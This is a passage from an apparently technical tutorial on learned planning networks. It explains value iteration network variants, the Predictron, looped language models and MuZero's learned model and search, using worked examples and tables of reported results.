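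Another explanation they offer for the result is that the bias might be useful but the VIN too hard to train for the benefit to show. Results from a variant called the Hyper-VIN support this. It predicts a separate set of kernels for each cell from the map, so it can represent blocked moves and, with the right weights, carry out exact value iteration. In the four-direction mazes, exact value iteration with 20 sweeps found shortest paths from 94.2% of positions, presumably because the rest were too far from the goal. Gradient descent did not find weights that matched this, and the trained Hyper-VIN found shortest paths from only 75.1% of positions, fewer than the ordinary VIN.

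### Letting the map decide where values can spread

Nardelli and colleagues dropped the VIN's assumption that a move has the same effect in every cell. They tried two designs, both trained by reinforcement learning.

Value Propagation, or VProp, uses a small convolutional network to compute three numbers between 0 and 1 for each cell: a reward for entering it, a penalty for leaving it, and a propagation factor p. The factor acts as a discount that varies by cell, so values spread through cells where p is near 1 and stop where it is near 0. The planning iterations have no weights of their own. If the entry reward and leaving penalty are equal at the goal, the agent gains nothing by leaving and returning, which avoids the VIN's problem of counting the goal's reward repeatedly.

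VProp can still represent a wall by a penalty instead of a low p, and such a penalty may be too small on a larger map. The second design, Max-Propagation or MVProp, makes this impossible. It has one reward r and one factor p per cell, starts with v = r, and repeats the update

v(i, j) ← max of v(i, j) and, over the neighbours n, r(i, j) + p(i, j) · [ v(n) − r(i, j) ].

Suppose r is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and p is 0.9 in free cells and 0 in walls. The values are 1 at the goal, 0.9 one step away, 0.81 two steps away and so on, while walls stay at 0. The agent moves to the neighbour with the highest value, so it takes even a very long detour rather than enter a wall. However, p has to be learned accurately. If training left p at 0.05 in walls, a wall beside the goal would have a value of 0.05, higher than a free cell 29 steps away (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

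Nardelli and colleagues report these success rates, averaged over five training runs:

| Maps | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16×16, from the original VIN tests | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 32×32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 64×64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

VProp's decline on larger maps is consistent with the explanation about penalties. MVProp scored perfectly but is less general, because its design assumes that every move succeeds and leads to a known neighbour. This leaves it little to learn beyond identifying the goal and the walls. MVProp still coped with moving enemies. After training with them on 8×8 maps, it also performed well on 32×32 maps, replanning at every step.

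### Moves that are not available

Ishida and Henriques corrected the same fault in a different way. Value iteration takes its maximum over the actions available in a state, whereas a VIN treats every action as available everywhere. Their network, CALVIN, predicts the availability A(s, a) of each action, a number between 0 and 1, and uses it in the update:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · A(s, a) · Σ P(s′ − s | a) · V(s′).

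The movement probabilities P are still the same in every cell, as in a VIN. When a wall blocks a move, A is near 0, so value from the far side can't pass through, and R becomes a learned penalty. CALVIN also has a "done" action that ends the task at the goal. Learning availability from the final moves alone did not work well, so Ishida and Henriques added training targets for the availability and movement predictions, taken from the same demonstrations.

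CALVIN failed to rank every legal move above every collision in 1.6% of states, compared with 24.6% for a VIN in the same test. After training on 4,000 mazes of 15×15 cells, CALVIN reached the goal in 99.0% of new mazes, the GPPN in 91.3% and the VIN in 75.6%. When the agent could see only two cells ahead and had to explore, the success rates were 48.0% for CALVIN, 8.5% for the GPPN and 3.6% for the VIN. Giving more weight to training examples near the goal raised CALVIN's success rate in that task to 92.2% but left the other two below 12%.

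CALVIN's advantage almost disappeared on indoor photographs taken by a robot. In new scenes, CALVIN found the target object in 47.6% of trials, compared with 45.0% for the VIN and 44.0% for the GPPN. The comparison is weak because there were only three new scenes, but a better planner can't help much if the network fails to recognise what the photographs show.

### Training through thousands of layers

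With 3×3 kernels, a path of 1,800 steps needs about 1,800 iterations, and training multiplies derivatives through all of them. Over 5,000 layers, a gradient that shrank by 1% per layer would fall to about 10⁻²² of its original size, and one that grew by 1% per layer would increase by a factor of about 10²¹.

One remedy is to give gradients a shorter route. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added connections that skip over groups of layers, and successfully trained networks with up to 300 layers on 25×25 mazes. An ordinary VIN with 300 layers trained poorly on the same mazes.

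*Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) went much further with the Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN). A convolutional layer takes the 3×3 patch of map around each cell as input and produces that cell's own transition kernels. This layer needs 324 weights for four actions, while a VIN with kernels of the same size needs 36. The idea resembles the Hyper-VIN, which trained badly, but two further changes made the DT-VIN trainable.

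The first is a softmax, which turns each kernel's weights into positive numbers that add up to 1. This makes them valid probabilities, which an ordinary VIN does not guarantee. It also keeps the gradients from growing, because each step back through the planning layers only divides the error signal among neighbouring cells. Without the softmax, the gradients exploded and the network failed on every task.

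The other change, the adaptive highway loss, uses the length of the shortest path in each training example. If the path has 50 steps, training compares the expert's move with the move implied by the values at layer 50, layer 60 and every tenth layer after that. The error at layer 50 travels back through only 50 layers. Since all layers use the same transition kernels, what the network learns from short paths also applies to long ones. Layers before the 50th are exempt because information from the goal has not yet reached the start. Applying the loss to every layer made the results worse than leaving it out.

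Wang, Wu and colleagues trained each network on 25,000 mazes and chose its best depth. The table gives the share of new tasks in which the agent reached the goal.

| Maze and shortest path | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35×35, up to 100 steps | 68.4% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 100% |
| 35×35, 100 to 200 steps | 0% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 99.99% |
| 35×35, 200 to 300 steps | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
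| 100×100, up to 600 steps | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | 99.98% |
| 100×100, 600 to 1,200 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100×100, 1,200 to 1,800 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

The comparison with the GPPN on the largest mazes is not quite fair. Memory limits kept the GPPN to 600 layers, too few to carry information from the most distant goals, while DT-VIN had 5,000. Deep DT-VINs also need a lot of memory to train. On 35×35 mazes, a 600-layer version needed 53 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 4 for a VIN of the same depth.

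Much of this memory stores the results of every iteration for the gradient calculation. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, avoided storing them by calculating the gradient from only the values on which the iterations settle. For example, suppose a state gives a reward r and leads back to itself, with a discount of 0.9. Its final value satisfies v = r + 0.9v, so v = 10r, and the derivative of v with respect to r is 10 however many iterations it took to reach v. The method worked for both VINs and a version of the GPPN, and training stayed stable with more iterations. But the values must be close to settled, and performance dropped with only about ten iterations.

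### Bias, data and scale

Although the GPPN beat the VIN by having less structure, CALVIN beat the GPPN by adding structure. These results are compatible because the VIN falsely assumes that a move has the same effect everywhere. A network can improve on the VIN by dropping this assumption, as the GPPN does, or by replacing it with a true one, as CALVIN does. Replacing it seems to work better when data are scarce, as with CALVIN's 4,000 mazes. With 100,000 mazes, the GPPN found shortest paths from at least 99.7% of positions, so a better assumption could improve the results only slightly.

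Long paths are scarce even in a large training set. Wang, Wu and colleagues used every reachable cell as a starting point, which gives many more short paths than long ones. On 35×35 mazes, the GPPN succeeded on 95.7% of paths up to 100 steps and almost none of the longer ones, as one would expect from a network that has fitted the common cases without learning a general procedure. DT-VIN's success on long paths suggests that the right structure helps a network to extrapolate. But DT-VIN was also trained with a loss based on path lengths, and the GPPN wasn't, so the experiment can't separate the effects of structure and training.

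Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues come closer to separating them in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026). Their network joins neighbouring free cells in a graph, so walls block information by construction, but each cell updates its memory with learned gates, much as in a GPPN. In training, they correct the network's answer repeatedly during a run and pass gradients back through only the latest part of the run. The network solved 99.9% of new 30×30 mazes, while a similar network of the same size, trained conventionally with gradients passed back through all its steps, solved 5.8%. Without further training, the new network also solved 81% of 90×90 mazes and 47% of 120×120 mazes. A network can therefore extrapolate a long way without value iteration's sums and maxima if it represents the walls correctly and its training remains stable over long runs.

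The general-purpose network in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) has even less structure, with no built-in planning algorithm. After training on 39×39 mazes, it was nearly perfect on new mazes of that size, even on routes longer than those in training if it was applied repeatedly. It did worse on 99×99 mazes.

Building in an algorithm's exact operations can bring a guarantee that none of these networks has. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies networks suited to the Bellman–Ford algorithm. For each node, this algorithm repeatedly adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connection and takes the smallest sum as the node's new distance. The paper proves that if such a network has a low enough error on a few small graphs while using almost as few non-zero weights as possible, it must carry out the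 algorithm, and so works on graphs of any size. The proof shows that no network with fewer non-zero weights can fit those graphs. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and assumes that the network receives the correct graph. *MINAR* (2026) describes a method for finding such algorithms inside trained networks. The method recovered Bellman–Ford in one network, but showed that another, trained on breadth-first search, had learned a shortcut.

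### Compared with classical planners

On a known maze, classical planners outperform all of these networks. Breadth-first search, the pencil procedure described earlier, finds a shortest path in any maze that has one. It needs no training and visits each cell at most once, so a 100×100 maze takes at most 10,000 visits. DT-VIN, with 5,000 layers, still failed on 11% of the longest paths. Wang, Wu and colleagues themselves used a classical method, Dijkstra's algorithm, to calculate the path lengths for their tests.

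The case for learned planners is stronger when there is no map. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that classical planners usually need a separate system to build a map, and that engineers' rules for which ground is passable may not suit a particular robot. A network trained end to end could learn from experience which ground its robot can cross. But there is little evidence so far that VIN-like planners do this better. On the Mars photographs, a separately trained obstacle classifier with an exact planner beat the VIN, and on the robot's indoor photographs all three networks failed more than half the time.

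A classical planner can also find the route while a neural network controls only the movement. In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a reactive navigation network succeeded in 70.3% of maze trials. When it also received directions to intermediate points on a route found by A*, a classical search algorithm, its success rate rose to 98.8%.

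## The Predictron

A value iteration network holds a value for every cell of a map, which limits it to tasks that fit on a grid or a small graph. Pool doesn't fit, because its state includes the position and velocity of every ball. The Predictron, which Silver and colleagues described in 2016 and published in 2017, starts from an internal summary of the situation instead of a map of states. It then predicts one course of events step by step and adds up the predicted rewards. The researchers suggest that this may scale much better in tasks without a natural two-dimensional layout.

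The Predictron also has a narrower task, which is to predict how much reward will follow from a situation, without choosing actions. It models a Markov reward process, which is an MDP without actions. Each state leads to a next state, a reward and a discount, possibly with some randomness. One example is a pool table after the cue ball starts rolling, when physics alone determines what happens next. Another is a maze with a walker who always follows the same rule.

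### Abstract states and internal steps

The network has three parts:

1. Encoder. A small convolutional network converts the input, such as a picture of a maze, into an abstract state s₀.
2. Core. From each abstract state sₖ, the core computes the next abstract state sₖ₊₁, a reward rₖ₊₁, a discount γₖ₊₁ and a gate λₖ. The discounts and gates lie between 0 and 1.
3. Value network. This reads each abstract state sₖ and outputs vₖ, an estimate of all the reward still to come from there.

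The core runs up to 16 times, using the same weights each time in the recurrent version. Each run has three convolutional layers, and the full network is 52 layers deep. For a 20×20 maze, an abstract state consists of 32 maps of 20×20 numbers, and the training objective doesn't specify what any of them should represent.

One internal step need not match one step of real time. Silver and colleagues give the example of an abstract step that takes an agent to the end of a corridor. Suppose the agent is ten steps from a reward of 1 and the real discount is 0.9 per step, so the true value is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The Predictron could reach this number in ten internal steps, each with a discount of 0.9. It could also take one step with no reward, a discount of 0.39 and a value of 1 at the far end. Or it could predict a reward of 0.39 and a discount of 0 on the first step. All three give the same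 value, so the internal rewards and discounts need not match the real ones.

### From internal steps to one prediction

After k internal steps, the network can stop and use the value network's estimate for everything that remains. This gives the k-step return:

gₖ = r₁ + γ₁(r₂ + γ₂(… + γₖ₋₁(rₖ + γₖvₖ)…)).

With k = 0 this is just v₀, the direct estimate that an ordinary value network would make. With k = 1 it is r₁ + γ₁v₁, and so on up to the deepest step, K. The gates then combine these returns into a weighted average, the λ-weighted return:

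g_λ = w₀g₀ + w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K,

where wₖ = (1 − λₖ) · λ₀λ₁…λₖ₋₁ for k < K, and w_K = λ₀λ₁…λ_K₋₁.

Each gate sets the fraction of the remaining weight that passes to deeper steps. A gate of 0 puts all the remaining weight on the return at that depth, and a gate of 1 passes it all to later returns. The weights always add up to 1.

In a two-step example, the rewards r₁ and r₂ are both 1, the discounts γ₁ and γ₂ and both gates are 0.5, and the values are v₀ = 2, v₁ = 4 and v₂ = 10.

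| Internal steps | Return | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 10) = 4 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 |

The output is 2.75. The network can also compute this by working backwards from the last step. At step 1, it averages the value 4 with 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and gets 5. At the start, it averages the value 2 with 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 and gets 2.75. This backward pass closely resembles the update in value iteration, since both add a reward to a discounted later value, but it takes no maximum over actions.

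The scheme adapts TD(λ), a learning method Sutton published in 1988 that also mixes returns of different lengths. In the Predictron, the gates depend on the abstract state. When a network makes many predictions at once, each prediction has its own reward, discount and gate.

### Training

Each training example pairs a situation with its true outcome g, such as the total reward from a simulator run to the end. Each return gₖ has a loss of half its squared error, ½(g − gₖ)². Gradient descent on these losses adjusts the encoder, the core and the value network, so the direct estimate and all the deeper returns should approach g. The loss on the final output g_λ, ½(g − g_λ)², is used to adjust the weights that produce the gates.

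Suppose the true outcome in the example above is 4. The first return is then too low by 2, the second is too low by 1, and the third is correct. Raising the first gate from 0.5 to 0.6 would move the output from 2.75 to 2.9, closer to the true outcome, so training raises that gate and gives more weight to the deeper, more accurate returns.

The losses on the individual returns can count equally or in proportion to each return's weight in the output. Silver and colleagues call the second option usage weighting. In the example, it would give half of the total weight to the loss on the direct estimate and a quarter to the loss on each of the deeper returns. A return that the output hardly uses would receive very little training.

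### Learning from agreement, without labels

If a Predictron were perfect, all its returns would equal the true value on average, so they would agree with one another. The consistency update uses this to train on situations with no recorded outcome. It holds the combined output g_λ fixed and moves every individual return towards it. In the example, it would raise the direct estimate from 2 towards 2.75 and lower the other two returns.

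The update can do harm. If the true outcome is 4, it moves the only correct return away from 4. The method relies on labelled examples to make the combined output better than most of its components. Silver and colleagues tested it on maze predictions by following each labelled update with zero, one or nine consistency updates on unlabelled mazes. For a given number of labelled mazes, the error was highest with none and lowest with nine.

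A network's predictions can also agree but be useless, as when it predicts zero reward and zero value everywhere. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, studied this problem in agents that use learned models with actions. They compared several updates that make a model and its values agree, always alongside training on real experience, and they credit the Predictron with an earlier use of such updates. When the update adjusted both sides of the comparison, agents performed badly on Sokoban and five Atari video games, and the researchers suspect that the models drifted towards trivial solutions. When the target was held fixed, as in the Predictron, the agents learned faster than the baseline in all but one of these games. The improvement across all 57 Atari games was modest.

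They also tried Dyna's approach, in which imagined experience corrects the value predictions but not the model. With an abstract model, this consistently made the agents worse. An abstract model can therefore support predictions about real experience and still be an unreliable replacement for that experience in training.

### A model that only has to get the values right

The Predictron's losses compare its predicted sums of rewards with real outcomes. They contain no term for predicting the next image or the next real state, so the abstract states can take any form that makes those sums accurate. This addresses the criticism that some models reproduce video frames almost to the pixel but don't help an agent much. A model of pool can ignore the shade of the cloth and predict just as accurately if the shade doesn't affect where the balls go.

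Grimm, Barreto and colleagues later developed a theory of such models in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if updating any of those functions under any of those policies gives the same result with either model.

Suppose a junction leads to place A or place B with equal probability. A has a value of 2, B a value of 6, and a third place, C, a value of 4. A false model in which the junction always leads to C gives an expected value of 4, the same as the true model. Now suppose the model must also predict whether the agent will pass a fountain, which stands at A. The true probability is 0.5, but the false model gives 0. In this small case, adding the second prediction is enough to rule out every false model of the junction.

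Grimm and colleagues prove in general that as the set of policies and value functions grows, the set of acceptable models shrinks until only the true one remains. Stopping short of that point can help when a model's capacity is limited. In their experiments on small control tasks, limited-capacity models trained for value equivalence mostly led to better policies than those trained for accurate transitions, especially under the tightest limits.

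Silver and colleagues trained one Predictron on many predictions at once for a similar reason, to keep the model from overfitting to a single task. The theory fits the Predictron only loosely, because it concerns single updates over real states, whereas the Predictron learns its own states and has to get only the sums right. Grimm and colleagues list the Predictron among the applications of their principle but enter "None" under policies, because its model contains no actions. Its predictions hold for the behaviour in the training data. A Predictron trained on a walker who always follows one rule has no input for specifying that the walker turns left instead, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen then.

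Training for values can also go wrong when the model makes random predictions. In the junction example, suppose training compares one outcome sampled from the model with one from reality and penalises the squared difference between their values. The true model sometimes predicts A when the agent goes to B, and its average penalty is 8. The false model that always predicts C is off by 2 every time, for a penalty of 4, so training favours the false model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual losses of this family have this fault with random models and proposes a correction. It also proves that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values one step ahead, even in a random environment. The core in the Predictron experiments was deterministic, so this problem did not arise there.

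### Mazes and pool

Silver and colleagues tested the Predictron's accuracy on two tasks. In the first, the input was a random 20×20 maze with walls in 30% of its cells. For each of the 20 cells on the diagonal, the network had to predict whether an open path connected it to the bottom-right corner. Some answers are easy, such as those for wall cells, but many seem to require something like the pencil procedure for solving a maze. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ such mazes, so memorizing them would not help.

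The second task was a simulated pool table with four balls and four pockets. From five small colour images, the network had to predict 14 kinds of event for each ball:

- hitting another ball
- hitting the edge of the table
- entering each quarter of the table
- being in each quarter
- falling into each pocket

Each event has five discounts, from 0 (only the next moment counts) to 1 (the whole future counts equally), for a total of 14 × 4 × 5 = 280 predictions. A simulated shot could last up to 151 frames, far more than the network's 16 internal steps.

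The paper then tests versions of the design with parts removed. Error increased most when all the internal rewards were fixed at 0 and the discounts at 1, which leaves an ordinary network that produces a value estimate at each depth. The gates also reduced error, especially on pool, and usage weighting reduced it further. The version with all three features had the lowest error on both tasks.

The Predictron also made smaller errors than its ordinary deep network counterparts at all four depths tested, from 10 to 52 layers. This held with and without shared weights, and with and without skip connections, which let each layer add a change to its input instead of replacing it.

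The reward-and-discount structure must account for some of the Predictron's advantage over ordinary networks, because a version without rewards and discounts did clearly worse even though it could also learn from every depth. Extra feedback during training may account for some of the advantage too, since the Predictron was corrected on its estimate at every depth and the ordinary networks only on their final output. Size does not explain the advantage, since a Predictron with about 1.28 million weights was more accurate than an ordinary network with 4.85 million.

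It is less clear that the structure helps because the network has learned a model in the usual sense. The structure also helped in predicting whether a maze cell is connected to a corner, which is a yes-or-no fact with no rewards spread over time. It may simply be useful for a network to build its answer as a sum, with each step correcting or extending the sum so far.

### Choosing a shot

Silver and colleagues also tested whether better predictions led to better decisions. For each pool position, they considered 256 shots, combining 128 directions with two speeds for the white ball. The Predictron estimated how likely each shot was to pocket a coloured ball, and they ran the shot with the highest estimate in the simulator.

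Over 50 episodes, these shots pocketed 27 coloured balls. The same procedure pocketed 10 when an equally deep convolutional network replaced the Predictron. If the two networks were equally good and the balls fell independently, the Predictron would lead by at least this much only about once in 260 tries, so its lower prediction error seems to have had practical value. It is harder to judge how good 27 balls is in absolute terms without knowing how many random shots would pocket.

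### How deep each prediction goes

Because each prediction has its own gates, the network can rely on early steps for some predictions and on late steps for others. Silver and colleagues measured this with an effective depth, which they computed backwards from the last step:

dₖ = λₖ(1 + γₖ₊₁dₖ₊₁), with d_K = 0.

The depth of the whole prediction is d₀, which ranges from 0 when the first gate is closed to 16 when all the gates and discounts are 1. In the two-step example above, d₁ = 0.5 and d₀ = 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.625.

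In pool, the typical depth depended on the kind of event being predicted. For most kinds, predictions over longer time horizons also had greater depth. Depth varied between positions even for the same kind of prediction. Accuracy fell when all 280 predictions shared one set of gates.

The link between depth and time span partly results from how depth is measured. A prediction about only the next moment needs little from later steps, so its internal discounts may well be small, and small discounts lower the depth even when the gates are open. The drop in accuracy when gates are shared is better evidence that the flexibility is useful. The flexibility saves no computation, however, because the Predictron runs every internal step and then weights the results. A depth of 2 means only that the answer relies mainly on early steps.

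Some recent language models do stop early, using gates of almost the same form as the Predictron's. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, a language model that runs its input through the same stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, a gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model has reached that loop. The probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities of continuing after each earlier loop, which play the same role as the Predictron's gates. The overall probability of stopping at each loop also weights that loop's training loss, much like usage weighting.

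Training Ouro this way could lead the model to always use the last loop. Later loops usually give better answers, so training shifts weight towards them. They then receive more training and improve further, which shifts still more weight to them. An extra term in the loss prevents this by rewarding the gates for spreading their probabilities across the loops.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested whether gates should control the loss weights during training. On a synthetic arithmetic task, they trained looped networks with fixed loss weights that favoured early loops, then stopped looping once confidence in the answer was high enough. These networks reached 99% accuracy after an average of about 1.5 loops. Comparable networks with learned gates needed at least 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%. New gates fitted after training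 worked well on the networks trained with fixed weights but did not improve the others, so the problem was the training, not the gates' ability to choose a stopping point.

This suggests that the benefit of usage weighting may not carry over to other designs. It does not contradict the Predictron result, because the Predictron's gates learn from the error of the combined output, while the gates in these looped networks learn from the weighted losses themselves. Stopping early can still help with learned gates. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that Ouro was more accurate with a variable number of loops than with a fixed number, at every average depth.

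### Is it planning?

The Predictron performs only part of planning in the narrower sense of choosing an action by working out the consequences. It has no actions to choose from, and it does not compare alternatives, since each abstract state leads to exactly one successor. It rolls forward a single predicted course and estimates that course's value. Silver and colleagues use the term more broadly, titling their paper "End-to-End Learning and Planning" and calling the core's internal steps planning steps.

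"The Predictron: End-To-End Learning and Planning" justifies the word "planning" partly by how reinforcement learning researchers use it, which covers background planning such as Dyna's. The Predictron imagines a trajectory, and the consistency update uses it to improve the value estimates, so by this standard it plans. The paper also argues that an agent needs to predict the score of a game to plan well, and that if a model's predictions are accurate, the best plan in the model is also the best plan in the real game. This last claim requires accurate predictions for every plan the agent might consider, which a model trained on one fixed pattern of behaviour does not provide.

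The paper's most interesting evidence comes from a smaller experiment on 13×13 mazes. A simulated walker started in a random cell and took 60 steps. At each step it checked only which of the four neighbouring cells were walls, and a fixed table gave its move for each of the 16 possible patterns. The Predictron, with six internal steps, received the maze and the starting position and had to predict which cells the walker would visit. The training targets marked the visited cells but not the order of the visits.

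The error after training was close to zero. To see how the network made its predictions, Silver and colleagues took a few examples and drew each return, multiplied by its weight, as a picture of the maze. The trail appeared piece by piece from the walker's starting position, and each internal step often added several cells. A simple trail was complete after two steps, while more complicated ones took longer.

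These pictures are stronger evidence than a successful linear probe because each one shows an actual contribution to the output, which is by construction the sum of the weighted returns. They show that the network produced the trail in roughly the order the walker made it, although the targets did not require this order. This is good evidence of some kind of internal simulation.

The network's design may partly explain this order. Each run of the core contains three convolutional layers with 3×3 kernels, so information in the abstract state spreads at most three cells per step. This makes the parts of the trail near the start the easiest to work out first. The pictures also don't show whether the abstract states encode the walker's position, or how. Researchers could test this with a causal intervention, changing the abstract state after two steps and checking whether the rest of the trail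 moves to match.

The walker had no goal and followed a fixed table, so there was only one trail to find. A network that traces this trail correctly has predicted the walker's moves. However the network does this, the pictures are not evidence that it chooses actions.

The pool experiment comes closer to planning because it involved choosing among 256 shots. A short procedure outside the network made the choice by trying every shot and keeping the one with the best estimate. This procedure and the Predictron together form a simple search, but the procedure would also form one with an ordinary convolutional network. The Predictron contributed a more accurate estimate of each outcome. Silver and colleagues left giving an abstract model its own actions to future work, and DeepMind's MuZero later combined such a model with a tree search.

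## MuZero and what its learned model contains

A model that takes an action as input, unlike the Predictron's, can predict a different next state for each action, so a planner can use it to compare actions. Researchers built several abstract models of this kind between 2017 and 2019, including the one in DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero combined its model with Monte Carlo tree search and learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without access to their rules. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still uses MuZero as its example of a model learned for planning.

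### Abstract models with actions

Oh, Singh and Lee (2017), in *Value Prediction Network*, trained a network that takes an abstract state and an action and predicts the reward, the discount and the next abstract state. Each internal step stands for one real action, which was not true of the Predictron, though an action can be a long one, such as walking to the next junction. To plan n steps ahead, the network combines its value estimates from every depth:

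Qₙ(s, a) = r + γ · Vₙ(s′), where Vₙ(s) = (1/n) · V(s) + ((n − 1)/n) · max over a of Qₙ₋₁(s, a) and V₁(s) = V(s).

Suppose an action gives no reward, the discount is 0.9, the network values the next state at 4, and the best action from there has a one-step value of 6. Planning two steps ahead averages 4 and 6 to get 5, so the first action is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

Oh and colleagues tested this on small mazes in which the agent had 20 steps to collect as many goals as possible. With five-step planning, their network earned an average reward of 9.29, compared with 8.66 for a model-free network and 9.30 for a planner that predicted the whole next image. When the goals moved at random and actions sometimes repeated themselves, their network earned 8.11, the model-free network 7.85 and the image predictor 7.55. The image predictor tended to output an average of the possible next images, and the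 value of a blurred image is not the average value of the sharp ones. Their network avoided this problem because it was trained on values directly.

*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) went further and made the tree itself part of the network. TreeQN expands every possible sequence of actions to a fixed depth, estimates the value of each resulting state and passes the estimates back to the root. It combines them using a weighted average that favours high values, because a plain maximum would send gradients down only the best branch. Training can then adjust the model through the entire tree. A Value Prediction Network also uses its tree to choose actions and compute training targets, but gradients flow only along the sequence of actions the agent took. ATreeC is a version of TreeQN that outputs action probabilities.

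Expanding every branch takes a lot of computation. With four actions, a tree of depth 2 has 16 leaves and a tree of depth 10 has more than a million. A deeper search has to choose which branches to expand, as Monte Carlo tree search does.

### MuZero's model and MuZero's search

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi with a neural network and a tree search that used the real rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three learned functions:

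1. Representation. The function h turns the observations so far into an abstract state, s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
2. Dynamics. The function g takes an abstract state and an action and gives a reward and the next abstract state, (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
3. Prediction. The function f takes an abstract state and gives a policy and a value, (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

Before each move, the program applies h to the current position and builds a search tree from the result. It calls g to add a new leaf and f to evaluate it. Below the root, the tree contains only abstract states, and the program never checks them against the game.

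He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the formula for selecting branches. At each node, the search takes the action with the largest

Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where N again counts visits and c is about 1.25 in searches of ordinary size. Suppose a node has 16 visits. An untried action to which the policy gives a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 1.25 × 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. After four visits its bonus would be 0.5. An untried action with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.05, so the search will probably ignore it for a long time.

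| Part of MuZero | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Abstract states, transitions and rewards | Learned |
| Policy and leaf values | Learned |
| Formula for selecting branches | Hand-written, with learned numbers as inputs |
| Averaging of results | Hand-written |
| Choice of move from the visit counts | Hand-written |
| Simulations per search | Set by the designers: 800 in board games, 50 in Atari |

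MuZero is built to search. It generates candidate sequences of moves, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks a move accordingly, so we can tell that it searches without looking inside the network. How much the search improves the agent's play and how good the model is are questions that require evidence.

### How training shapes the model

Training starts from a position in a recorded game. The program encodes it, feeds in the next five actions that the agent actually took, and compares three predictions at each step with targets:

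- the reward, with the reward that the agent received
- the value, with the final result in a board game or, in Atari, with the next few real rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows
- the policy, with the share of visits that the search gave each action at that point in the game

The loss for a position at time t adds these errors over K = 5 steps:

loss = Σ [ error(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + error(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + error(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ], for k from 0 to K,

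plus a small penalty on large weights. Here u is the observed reward, z the value target and π the search's visit shares. Because of the last term, the network learns to guess immediately what a search would recommend. Better guesses then make the next search better, which gives better targets. AlphaZero learned in the same way.

Gradients pass through the chain of model steps but not through the search, so the search's discrete choices don't need to be differentiable. Keeping gradients out of the search also means the dynamics function gets feedback only on actions the agent took, so its predictions for other actions are extrapolations.

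### Results

In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero while using a smaller network for each evaluation. On the 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent. It beat R2D2 in 42 of those games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the length of the search after training. In Go, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules, even when searches lasted 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. MuZero still did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy network's choice. The researchers suggest the policy had already learned most of what the search could provide.

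### What a model can leave out

None of MuZero's losses compares an abstract state with a real one. This need not matter under the principle of value equivalence, introduced in the previous section, because a model is good enough if it gives the right values for the policies and functions that the planner uses. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) later simplified the condition to require that every policy in a given set have the same value function in the model as in the real environment.

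For example, the corridor of cells A, B and C, with a reward of 1 just beyond C and a discount of 0.9, could also contain a lamp that flickers at random. This makes six states, since the lamp can be on or off whichever cell the agent is in. "A with the lamp on" and "A with the lamp off" look different, but the best achievable value is 0.81 in both, and any policy that ignores the lamp has the same value in both. A model can therefore merge the two states for each cell without making any plan worse. If the lamp showed whether the exit was locked, merging the states would destroy information the agent needs.

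A qualifying model can also be wrong about which moves are possible, not just about irrelevant details. In a small grid world of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues found models that contained diagonal moves, which the real grid forbids, but still gave every policy its correct value because the errors balanced out.

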